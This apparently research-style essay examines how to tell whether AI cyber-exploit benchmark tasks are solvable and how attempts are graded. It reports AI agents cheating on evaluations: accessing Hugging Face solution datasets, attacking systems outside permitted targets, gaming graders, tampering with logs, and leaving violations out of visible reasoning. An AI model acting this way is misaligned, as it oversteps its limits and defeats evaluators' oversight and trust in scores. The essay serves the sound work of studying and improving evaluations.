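Private files also need secure storage. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed five stored datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges and solutions (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The company had earlier said the datasets contained the challenge solutions (quoted in Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) dates the correction to July 30 and notes that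 Hugging Face does not claim every file was a verified answer.

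## Finding out whether a task can be solved when no exploit is known

A task is solvable if at least one exploit for its stated vulnerability works under the benchmark's conditions, so finding one is enough to show that the task can be solved. A failed attempt rules out only what the agent tried, and no agent can try every possible input. Even a hundred failures may only mean that the agents lack a skill the task requires.

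For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, could not build an exploit for CVE-2023-6702, a V8 bug in ExploitBench, when given the bug's description and patch. Human researchers had already exploited the bug, though their exploits worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, which scores lower than Astra on the benchmark overall, built an exploit that works almost every time.

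After failing, Astra recalled a different bug, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to run its own code. This proved that the target could be broken, but not that the stated bug was enough to do it. ExploitGym has the same gap. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the stated vulnerability for only 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used it for 120. Wang and colleagues found that when agents used a different flaw, they had usually found it nearby while studying the stated one, and it was more powerful. Under the ExploitGym prompt quoted in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the stated vulnerability must contribute something useful to the attack, such as the ability to read or write memory, so triggering it and then breaking in by another route doesn't count.

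Contamination doesn't matter for this purpose. An exploit that works on the target proves that the task is solvable, even if the agent copied it from a published source and deserves no credit for skill.

A model's failure on a task is weak evidence that the task is unsolvable. Suppose that 584 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (65%) are solvable, the midpoint of an estimate discussed below. Mythos Preview, the best model in the study, solved 157 tasks and failed 741, so 427 of its failures (58%) would be on solvable tasks. Its failure on a task would therefore lower the chance that the task is solvable only from 65% to 58%. A second failure by the same model would lower it less, because a task the model has failed once is probably beyond its skill whether or not a solution exists.

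### Proving that no exploit exists

To prove a task unsolvable, one must show that every possible input fails. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide for every program whether some input will make it behave in a given way. The theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has limited memory, so in principle one could check every state it can be in, but a single kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible contents, which is too many to check.

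Researchers can still prove that particular flaws can't be exploited. An attacker may be unable to reach the faulty code, for example because the benchmark's build leaves that feature out. Or the flaw may have only harmless effects, like a one-byte overrun that always lands in unused padding. OpenZeppelin made similar arguments about EVMbench, where the contracts' own checks stopped the supposed attacks. Smart contracts suit such arguments because they are usually short and run the same way every time.

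Proving that a memory error in a C program can't be exploited is much harder. Once a program has written outside its proper memory, its source code no longer describes what it will do. The analyst has to work from the compiled program, find everything the stray write could change, and follow what the program later does with each changed value. A write that looks harmless may alter a stored length, which the program may then use to copy far too much data. The proof also applies to only one build, since a different compiler may put something valuable where the original build had padding.

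Wang and colleagues do not claim to have such proofs for ExploitGym. They list unexploitable vulnerabilities among the possible reasons for failure but don't identify the tasks affected.

### Judging a bug by its source

Benchmark makers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using bugs that someone has already exploited, such as those in Google's kernelCTF, or by planting flaws and writing exploits for them. They still need to run each exploit in the finished task, because an exploit written for one build may fail on another.

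For other bugs, who or what found the bug gives only a rough indication of whether it can be exploited. Among ExploitGym's V8 tasks, agents succeeded more often on bugs that people had reported than on bugs that Google's fuzzer had found. Wang and colleagues point out that people tend to report bugs with a clear security impact, while many of the fuzzer's crashes are shallow. That explanation is plausible, but some of the human reports may also have included exploits that the models had read, which would produce the same pattern.

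The makers started with 403 V8 bugs and kept 185, after building the vulnerable versions and confirming that the trigger inputs worked. From syzbot they took only high-severity memory errors and data races, which are bugs where the timing of two operations makes them interfere with each other. Selecting for severity probably raised the share of solvable tasks. Confirming the trigger inputs removed tasks that were certainly broken, but it could not show that the rest had an exploit.

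To be more realistic, some benchmarks include tasks that may not be solvable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which sets security objectives on real software and hardware without planting flaws or defining a route in advance. Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category, "Elite". Because no route is known, an unsolved Elite challenge could be extremely difficult or impossible.

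### Asking an expert

An experienced exploit developer can judge whether a crash is likely to be exploitable. The judgment depends mainly on how much of the corrupted data an attacker controls, where it lands, and what the program does with it afterwards. This helps sort tasks, but experts can mistake an exploitable crash for an unexploitable one, or the reverse.

A reviewer could easily have misjudged the V8 task that GPT-5.4 solved, because the trigger input causes only a harmless error on the normal build. GPT-5.4 identified which property of the input mattered, changed it, and found that the same bug let it read memory it should not have been able to reach. It built the rest of the attack from there. To judge the task correctly, the reviewer would have needed to study the cause of the bug as well as the supplied input.

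Experts can also underestimate what is practical. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's makers, had discussed a plan for a reliable exploit of CVE-2023-6702 with the person who wrote an earlier public exploit. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that the two quickly dismissed the plan as too complex. Mythos Preview later carried it out. The two already knew the bug was exploitable, so they were wrong about only one route, but a reviewer who dismisses the only workable route will wrongly call the task unsolvable.

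A verdict of "unexploitable" is therefore much stronger evidence when the reviewer gives a reason that others can check, such as code that the attacker can't reach. Without such a reason, the verdict shows only that another attempt failed.

Careful review of all 898 tasks would be expensive. Benchmark makers could instead draw a random sample and give experts plenty of time to write exploits for it. If the experts succeeded on 33 of 50 tasks, the makers would estimate that 66% of all the tasks can be solved, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The true share could be even higher, because experts also fail on some solvable tasks.

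### Measuring partial progress

An agent that fails may still have got close. The 16 separate checks in Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) show how far it progressed.

A grading program checks each capability automatically, so an agent can't pass by claiming one it doesn't have. To confirm that an input triggers the bug, the grader runs it on both the vulnerable and the fixed version of V8 and looks for a difference. To confirm that an agent can read memory anywhere in the process, the grader hides a random number at some address and asks the agent's code to fetch it. It repeats the memory tests with the data arranged differently, so an address copied from an earlier run won't work.

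Good partial progress is fairly strong evidence that a task is solvable. In the main set-up, GPT-5.5 worked on a bug in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. It could read and write memory outside the sandbox and redirect the processor, but failed to run code of its choice. It succeeded on the same bug when OpenAI's own agent program replaced the benchmark's.

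Poor progress is much weaker evidence about whether a task can be solved. The publicly available models built no useful attack capabilities from bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a page runs. Mythos Preview then achieved code execution on some of these bugs, so those were exploitable and the other models had lacked the skill.

An agent that demonstrates every capability also doesn't necessarily have a working exploit. Once an agent demonstrates a capability, ExploitBench credits it for the rest of the attempt, even if the agent's later programs cannot reproduce it. An agent might read memory with one program and write memory with another without being able to do both in the same attack. The checks also rely on test functions that ExploitBench's makers built into V8, and writing equivalents for the 161 userspace projects in ExploitGym would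 be a large job.

ExploitBench's results since May show how quickly models can solve tasks that had seemed unsolvable. Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs in their main set-up. Cheng and colleagues give 21 after adding runs in which the software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. If the benchmark's makers had then removed the other 20 as unsolvable, they would probably have been wrong about most of them, because Astra scored 100% in September. OpenAI gives a bug full credit if any of five attempts ends in code execution, so Astra must have run its own code on all 41 targets. On at least one target it used a different bug from the intended one, and OpenAI does not say how many other times it did so.

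OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports results on 20 newer V8 bugs from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0%, but OpenAI warns that some of these bugs may not allow code execution under the test conditions, so the maximum possible score is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, so the first test had counted about half of what it could do as failure.

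### Pooling the successes of many agents

A verified success by any agent shows that a task can be solved. In two-hour runs, the seven models tested on ExploitGym solved 190 different tasks between them, a total calculated by adding up the published overlaps. Runs of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 with six hours per task raised the total to 239, so at least 26.6% of the 898 tasks are solvable.

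Even when new successes become rare, the floor can still be far below the total. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within half an hour and made almost no further progress in six hours, although more than 200 other tasks had been shown to be solvable. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes a similar difference between two later models. Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but fell behind at six hours.

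Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate a total from two incomplete counts. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. In general, if the two catches contain *a* and *b* fish and *m* fish appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b*/*m*.

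On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (the first catch) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (the second). Both models solved 91 of the same tasks, so the estimate is 157 × 120/91, or about 207 solvable tasks. This is too low, because agents had already solved 239.

The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch and that being in one catch doesn't affect the chance of being in the other. Tasks vary enormously in difficulty, and both agents tend to solve the easy ones. The overlap is then large even if many harder tasks remain. Suppose a benchmark has 600 solvable tasks, and two equally capable agents work on them independently:

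| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Success rate of each agent | 60% | 5% | 23.3% |
| Solved by each agent | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Solved by both agents | 72 | 1 | 73 |

The formula gives 140 × 140/73, or about 268, which is less than half the true number. If each agent's 140 successes had been spread evenly over the 600 tasks, the agents would have shared only about 33, and the formula would have given about 600.

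ExploitGym's actual results follow this pattern. If about 584 tasks were solvable and the two agents' successes were unrelated, both agents would have solved about 32 of the same tasks, but the actual overlap was almost three times as large.

The estimate of 207 may be a fair guess at how many tasks agents of this kind could solve in two hours, since it is slightly above the 190 that all seven models solved in that time. It is less reasonable as an estimate of how many tasks can be solved at all, because tasks that neither agent had any chance of solving can't affect the formula. Separate estimates for userspace programs, V8 and the kernel would reduce the error from mixing easy and hard targets, but they would miss those tasks too.

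### What share of ExploitGym is solvable?

*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* gives the best available figure. It reports that ExploitGym's makers, when asked by email, informally estimated that 60 to 70% of the tasks are solvable with mitigations off. The makers know the tasks well, but the post does not explain how they reached this estimate, and they may have based it on judgement rather than a count.

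The estimate makes a large difference to what the scores mean. The percentages below are arithmetic from the published counts.

| Tasks counted | Number | Mythos Preview (157 solved) | GPT-5.5 (120 solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 898 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| Solvable tasks, if 70% are | 629 | 25.0% | 19.1% |
| Solvable tasks, if 60% are | 539 | 29.1% | 22.3% |
| Tasks solved in any of the original runs | 239 | 65.7% | 50.2% |

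The last row makes Mythos Preview look far more capable than the first row does, although its performance is the same in both. The 239 tasks are a poor denominator because they include only tasks that these agents solved. A stronger model could solve a hundred tasks outside this set, which would lower every earlier model's percentage.

The first and last rows are still useful as limits. Unless someone proves that some tasks are unsolvable, Mythos Preview's true success rate on solvable tasks could be anywhere from 17.5% to 65.7%. Each newly solved task lowers the upper limit, and each proof that a task is impossible raises the lower limit. Benchmark makers could publish the number of tasks in each group so readers can calculate both limits for any model.

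Newer models have probably raised the floor. OpenAI's launch announcement gives these ExploitGym scores:

- GPT-6 Astra: 42.4%
- Claude Mythos 5.1: 30.4%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3%
- Claude Mythos 5: 28.4%
- Claude Opus 5: 22.0%

The announcement does not state the number of tasks or whether mitigations were on. Astra's score corresponds to about 381 tasks out of 898, or 368 out of the 869 in the packaged release. If OpenAI averaged several attempts per task, Astra solved at least that many tasks at least once. If at least 381 tasks are solvable, Mythos Preview's original 157 successes would be at most 41% of them.

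This new floor depends on Astra having used the stated vulnerabilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) understood that OpenAI's ExploitGym runs in July did not check this, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. If the runs behind the September score also left out the check, some of Astra's successes do not show that the tasks are solvable. In the original study, only 57% of GPT-5.5's flags came from the stated vulnerability. At that rate, Astra's score would show that at least about 24% of the tasks are solvable, which is less than the 26.6% already established. Astra's rate may be quite different, but a benchmark maker would need the verified list of solved tasks before relying on the higher floor.

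If the 42.4% consists of valid successes with mitigations off, it fits the makers' estimate and means Astra solves roughly 61 to 71% of the solvable tasks. ExploitGym may then have much less room for improvement than the score suggests, and a future model that scored 65% might have solved every solvable task.

### What mitigations do to solvability

The 60 to 70% estimate applies only with mitigations off. Turning them on should only reduce the number of solvable tasks, because an exploit that works with mitigations on will normally also work with them off, perhaps after small changes.

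Wang and colleagues turned the mitigations on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. The table shows the number of successes before and after for the three models that still solved at least one.

| Model | Userspace | V8 | Linux kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

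The other four models had a total of 38 successes without mitigations and none with mitigations on. Across all models, 69 successes remained with mitigations on: 37 on userspace programs, 20 on V8 and 12 on the kernel. These totals count a task twice if two models solved it. Adding the highest single-model count in each category gives at least 50 different tasks, so the experiment proves that between 50 and 69 tasks (5.6 to 7.7% of the benchmark) can be solved with mitigations on.

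The experiment can't show that the remaining tasks became impossible. Mythos Preview lost 112 of its 157 successes, but another attempt or more time might have recovered some of them. The researchers also did not repeat tasks that a model had failed without mitigations. This was a sensible way to reduce the number of runs, but a model that failed by bad luck the first time might have succeeded on the second run.

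Some mitigations can make a task impossible, while others mainly make an exploit less likely to succeed. For example, one Linux kernel setting disables user namespaces, which give an ordinary program extra powers inside its own restricted area and so let it reach more of the kernel's code. If the faulty code can only be reached that way, disabling user namespaces rules out every exploit for that bug.

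Randomised addresses are different because an attacker can sometimes guess them. Some of the agents changed only part of an address and retried until the guess was right. If there are 16 equally likely values and the program picks a new one on each run, a single guess succeeds about 6% of the time, but 50 guesses have a 96% chance of including a correct one. ExploitGym allows repeated attacks and lets the agent reset the target, so a task like this is solvable there, but the attack would usually fail if only one try were allowed.

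The rules can also determine whether a V8 task is solvable. If the stated bug corrupts only memory inside the V8 sandbox, the agent needs a separate way out. Agents in the study used escape techniques that researchers had already documented. Such a task is solvable if the rules allow the agent to combine the stated bug with a known escape, but may not be if the agent can use only the stated bug.

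A single figure for the share of a benchmark's tasks that can be solved therefore doesn't mean much without the mitigation settings, the number of tries and the rules on combining flaws. Software versions matter too, so ExploitBench fixes the date of every package and library that goes into its targets.

### Faulty tasks in CyberGym

A task can be broken even if the vulnerability it is built around is real. The security company depthfirst claims in a blog post, *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, that some CyberGym tasks have this problem.

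When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best systems solved about 20% of its tasks. Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%. One company examined the failures in its own research and found that some were not the agent's fault. In some cases, the test software's restrictions interfered, or the crash did not match the one the grader expected. In others, the description, the patch and the official answer did not all describe the same vulnerability, so an agent that followed the description correctly could still fail.

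depthfirst concludes that the practical maximum is below 100% and that the difference between 90% and 95% may have little to do with security skill. It gives no counts and names no faulty tasks, so outsiders can't check the claim. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it has built an internal benchmark of its own. The scores do at least limit the size of the problem. If a system has really solved more than 90% of the 1,507 tasks, fewer than about 151 can be unsolvable.

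OpenAI found a similar fault in another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can discover vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines. Its public grader could not always determine whether an agent's input had triggered the intended flaw, so scores were too low. OpenAI improved the grader and reported the change to the benchmark's maintainer.

These cases show that a working reference solution is not quite enough to establish that a task can be solved. Every CyberGym task includes an input that triggers a real crash, but the description may still direct the agent to the wrong place. Benchmark makers also need to confirm that someone with only the agent's information could find the solution, and that the grader would accept it.

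### How agents respond to tasks they cannot solve

Impossible tasks waste money. Based on the published averages, each ExploitGym task that GPT-5.5 failed cost about $36. If 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible and cost as much as other failures, they account for about $9,800 to $13,000 of the roughly $31,000 cost of each full run.

Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging the vulnerability unexploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task and solved seven, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, spent 67 minutes and solved 15, so some of the newer model's early exits were probably mistakes.

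Many of these verdicts may also have been right. If the makers' estimate is correct, an agent that called every task unexploitable would be right 30 to 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the agents' verdicts were correct. They could identify some of the wrong ones by checking whether another agent solved the same task. For a task that nobody has solved, an agent's verdict may be the best evidence there is, especially if the agent gives a specific reason that a reviewer can confirm.

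ExploitGym gives an agent that correctly explains why a bug can't be exploited the same zero as one that abandons a solvable task. Yet people who defend software need such explanations to decide which patches are urgent. The scoring favours agents that keep trying whether or not the task can be solved.

Persistence can also lead an agent away from the task. In a few ExploitGym attempts, agents concluded that the stated vulnerability was unexploitable and began searching the program for new ones. These agents stayed within the test environment, and the judges rejected the resulting flags. The July attack on Hugging Face went much further. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that cheated had usually received a task that was unintentionally impossible.

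OpenAI has since tested how its models behave on difficult or impossible ExploitGym tasks when they can reach a vulnerable system outside the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the permitted target in 48.2% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI also found that Astra often reasoned about how the test worked, mainly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

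Astra did worse in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave it hard security challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

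## Running and scoring attempts without a reference exploit

Evaluators can score an exploit without a reference exploit because a working exploit has an effect they can observe. They hide a secret that the agent can read only by breaking in, or they watch the target for a change that the attack is supposed to cause. ExploitGym can therefore use the same check for its syzbot bugs, most of which have no known exploit, and its kernelCTF bugs, which all have one.

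### Checking what the attack does

Comparing an agent's exploit with a known one can make its score too low or too high. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score draft exploits against published ones, a draft could lose points for taking a different but workable route, or gain points for resembling the published exploit even if it didn't work. Running the exploit and checking its effect avoids both problems.

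ExploitGym generates a new flag for each target and stores it where the agent has no permission to read it. In the userspace tasks, according to Wang and colleagues, the vulnerable program runs under an account with almost no rights. A small helper program on the same machine can read the flag with administrator rights, so an agent can get the flag by taking control of the vulnerable program and running the helper, but not by only crashing the program.

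Changing the flag also stops models from passing with a memorised or guessed flag. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, checked 14 models for guessing. All of them had tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, for example by combining words from the challenge text, but none of the guesses was right.

CVE-Bench, whose tasks are web applications, looks for a change on the target server instead. The agent might have to create a particular file or make the server stop responding, and the grader repeatedly checks whether this has happened. Such effects are less specific than a flag, because a server can stop responding for many reasons besides the vulnerability in the task, while an agent will almost never produce a long random flag by accident.

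An effect is also weak evidence that an exploit works if the agent's own code can produce it. *I Can’t Believe It’s Not a Valid Exploit* (2026) introduces PoC-Gym, a system in which language models write exploits for known flaws in Java projects. Each exploit must enter the software through a public function, trigger the flaw and produce an observable signal of success. Many exploits that seemed to succeed were invalid because the models made mistakes. Extra checks caught some of these but did not help the models write more valid exploits.

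*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in an imaginary benchmark. An agent writes a testing tool that contains a memory error. The tool crashes, the agent attributes the crash to the target, and a grader that accepts any crash gives the agent credit. A flag on a separate machine prevents this mistake because the agent's own tools cannot produce the flag's value.

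### Flags captured by another route

A captured flag shows that the agent ran unauthorised code on the target, but not which flaw let it in. Large programs usually contain several flaws, and a benchmark of known vulnerabilities has to run old versions, which often have other bugs that people have found since. ExploitGym therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the agent captures the flag and a model judge classifies the exploit as using the vulnerability named in the task.

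| Model | Flags captured | Verified successes | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 77.8% |
| All seven | 575 | 369 | 64.2% |

More than a third of the captured flags did not count as verified successes. (Wang and colleagues report 56.7% for GPT-5.5, which would mean 119 successes rather than 120.) The choice of measure also changes how the models compare. Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 31% more verified successes. Opus 4.6 captured four times as many flags as Opus 4.7 but had only about twice as many verified successes.

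Wang and colleagues give several reasons for using verified successes as their main measure. Other flaws in the program may be much easier to exploit, and agents may already know about flaws in older software. Requiring every agent to exploit the same vulnerability makes the comparison fairer and lets defenders see how serious that vulnerability is.

Using older software in a benchmark can allow a form of training contamination, because a model may recall other bugs in that software. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed to exploit the stated V8 bug, but recalled a different one and used it to run its own code. A score based only on flags would have counted this as solving the task.

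The flag count, however, is arguably the better number for judging the risk of misuse, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. GPT-5.5 broke into 90 targets by routes that ExploitGym did not count, and ignoring them would understate what the model could do to unpatched software. The flag count could be too high for fully updated software, since developers may have fixed some of the alternative flaws long ago, so it makes sense to publish both numbers.

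Evaluators can catch some alternative routes without a judge by running the finished exploit against a patched copy of the target. If the exploit still captures the flag, it must have used something other than the flaw that the patch fixed. A failure is harder to interpret, because the patch may have shifted the program's code or data in memory, which can break even an exploit that doesn't use that flaw. The test is more reliable for web applications, where exploits seldom depend on exact memory addresses. BountyBench compares vulnerable and patched versions in this way.

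### How the model judge works

ExploitGym uses two agents as judges, OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. Each judge receives the description of the vulnerability, the trigger input, the full transcript of the attempt and the exploit files, and it can open files and follow up details over several steps. It decides whether the tested agent used the stated vulnerability, and should reject an attempt that succeeded through an unrelated shortcut, such as an easier bug or a reproduced public exploit. The verdict stands if both judges agree, and people decide otherwise.

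To test the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 attempts that had captured a flag, drawn from different agents and all three kinds of target. They recorded whether each exploit reached and triggered the intended code. They dropped one attempt because neither was sure, which left 30 exploits of the intended bug and 28 of other bugs. Codex CLI agreed with the human label in all 58 cases. Claude Code agreed in 56 and accepted exploits of unrelated bugs as valid in the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for Codex CLI and 0.931 for Claude Code.

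These results are good, but the sample is small. A judge that rejects all 28 unrelated exploits could still accept up to about 12% of such exploits in the long run (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Claude Code accepted 2 of the 28, which gives an interval of about 1% to 24%.

In the main experiment, both judges scored 313 flags and agreed on 294 (93.9%). The other 19 went to human reviewers. Neither judge was clearly more lenient. This agreement shows that few verdicts depended on which judge gave them, but it doesn't prove that the verdicts were right, since two models can make the same mistake.

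The 313 flags match the number captured by the five models other than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic helped to run those two, and only Claude Code judged their 262 flags. The top score in the study therefore depends on a single judge, made by the same company as the model it was judging, and both of the judge's known errors were accepting exploits it should have rejected. If Claude Code accepts 2 of every 28 unrelated exploits, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes are false. At the upper end of the interval, about 21 are false, which would leave Mythos Preview with 136 successes, still ahead of GPT-5.5. The ranking is therefore fairly safe, but having Codex CLI judge the same transcripts would be an easy improvement.

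### What the judge cannot see

The judges are instructed to reject reproduced public exploits, but the validation on 58 labelled attempts did not test whether they can recognise them. The human labels recorded only whether an exploit used the intended bug, and a copy of a public exploit for that bug does use it.

The transcript will normally show an agent downloading an exploit during the test, but an exploit recalled from training leaves no such record. The judge, like CTF-Abacus, can therefore miss recalled exploits, because the model can present each remembered step as fresh reasoning. The judge might recognise an exploit it has also memorised, but the material Wang and colleagues list as its input does not include known exploits for comparison.

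For the kernelCTF tasks, ExploitGym's makers could give the judge the public exploits. The judge could then look for details that the agent's exploit shares with the public one and that the task does not require, such as the same arbitrary numbers or unnecessary steps. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* provides some evidence that this kind of information helps. It reports that CAISI's AI reviewers raised many false alarms on hacking contests until they received the intended solutions, after which they became much more reliable. A benchmark cannot give its reviewers a solution if nobody has written one, but an agent also has less to copy in that case.

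Reading the model's reasoning is not a dependable substitute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models' visible reasoning revealed that they were breaking the rules of a test. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it broke the rules, because the model controls how much it writes before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. These figures cover forbidden actions. A remembered exploit is probably even harder to spot, because there is no rule to reason about and the model may be unable to identify where an idea came from.

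Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models did not consistently admit to breaking the rules, and that they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

### Leaks that CAISI found in its transcripts

CAISI's review of its own past tests is the most useful documented record of run-time leakage. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the results in November 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that invalidates the score. They divide cheating into "solution contamination", in which the agent obtains the solution during the test (run-time leakage), and "grader gaming", in which the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

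CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used several language models as reviewers (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each reviewer received a transcript, the original score, a list of known ways to cheat with examples, and information about the intended solution, which for Cybench included write-ups and reference exploits. The reviewer rated its confidence in each suspected violation from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI counted a violation if the average confidence was at least 5, and people confirmed every successful case it reported.

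On Cybench, CAISI found four successes that came from solutions published online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It found none by the other models. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted what it found. The four successes made up 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts, a lower bound because the reviewers may have missed some. In *CTFusion*, web search nearly doubled the success rate on old challenges, but there the prompt told the agent to search.

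In another Cybench leak, agents found a solution string that somebody had accidentally left in a task's configuration file. A network filter would not have prevented this, and neither would choosing a vulnerability from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Grader gaming was more common on CVE-Bench. CAISI used its own version with 15 tasks, some of them private. In at least 4.8% of the transcripts, the agent caused the required effect on the server without exploiting the intended vulnerability. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request to put the server into an endless loop. The model instead overwhelmed the server with random data, and the grader recorded a success. Several of the 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found, so the gaming was largely due to flaws in the tasks.

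Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On both benchmarks, some agents removed the protections from their local copy of the target, presumably to change the remote target as well. This never worked because the two copies were separate.

The most recent model in CAISI's review was GPT-5, so its rates are a poor guide to how often current models would succeed. The kinds of leak are still relevant because they come mainly from how people set up the tests.

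### Repairing the checks in CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench had similar problems, which were fixed in version 2.0. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) sets out two conditions for a valid benchmark. An agent should be able to complete a task only by using the skill the task is meant to test, and the grader should record a success only if the agent has completed the task.

One fault concerned attacks where the agent must make a web application contact a server it should not contact. The old grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server. The researchers became suspicious when an agent running GPT-4o, which was not an especially strong model, kept passing a fairly complex task of this kind. They found that the agent had contacted the server itself. In version 2.0, the server accepts traffic only from the web application. The change affected three tasks and lowered agents' success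 rates by up to 10%.

A second fault affected nine tasks in which the agent attacks an application's database. The old grader searched the database's log for a particular command, so an agent could pass by placing the command where the database would never execute it. The new version requires the agent to retrieve data from a specific part of the database, much as ExploitGym requires a flag. Success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

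Both repairs stop relying on a sign that often accompanies a successful attack and instead require evidence that is much harder to produce without one. The lower scores are not evidence that the models got worse, and results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Zhu and colleagues also fixed smaller faults. Two tasks had treated a failed login as a success, and one had let attackers open the administrator's page without a password. One application contained several of the benchmark's vulnerabilities in the same version, so the researchers changed its set-up to stop agents from exploiting all of them at once. Closing off alternative routes like this reduces the need for a judge, but it works only for flaws a benchmark's makers know about, and ExploitGym's agents often found others.

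Version 2.0 also generates secrets when the test starts instead of using fixed ones, in case new models have seen those in training. A starting value called a seed determines all the secrets. An evaluator has to change the seed between runs, because reusing it would normally produce the same secrets.

### How often agents break the rules

AISI measured agents' attempts to cheat across its own cyber tests and published the results in July 2026. In these tests, agents search for flags in simulated systems, and each task has rules and a defined scope. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the scope or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. A language model checked each transcript, including any visible reasoning. It may have missed some cases, so the results are lower bounds.

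The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. Each model had 475 test runs, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of them (14.1%). The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The agents searched the internet for solutions, probed the testing software for answers, or attacked systems that were not the target. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI thinks the differences depend largely on how each developer trained its models.

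These rates are far higher than CAISI's, mainly because CAISI counts only successful cheating, while AISI also counts failed attempts. AISI says that people review the transcripts behind its published capability scores and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. This assurance is reasonable, but it can't rule out cheating that the reviewers missed.

The rates also depend on the test conditions. AISI says it normally allowed internet access in its cyber tests, as many other evaluators did, to measure the most a model could do. Agents in a closed environment have fewer rules to break, so the rates can't be used to predict how often agents would cheat on a benchmark such as ExploitGym, which blocks most of the internet.

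Evaluators cannot rely on the agent's good behaviour. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a security benchmark is itself a target, because agents can use the skill it measures to attack it. If the task is to exploit a well-protected program and the benchmark runs on an ordinary server, breaking into the benchmark may be easier. This happened in July 2026, when agents running ExploitGym at OpenAI found a general way to cheat within four hours. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that the agents then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheat and also tried to tamper with logs.

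### Preparing, running and reporting a test

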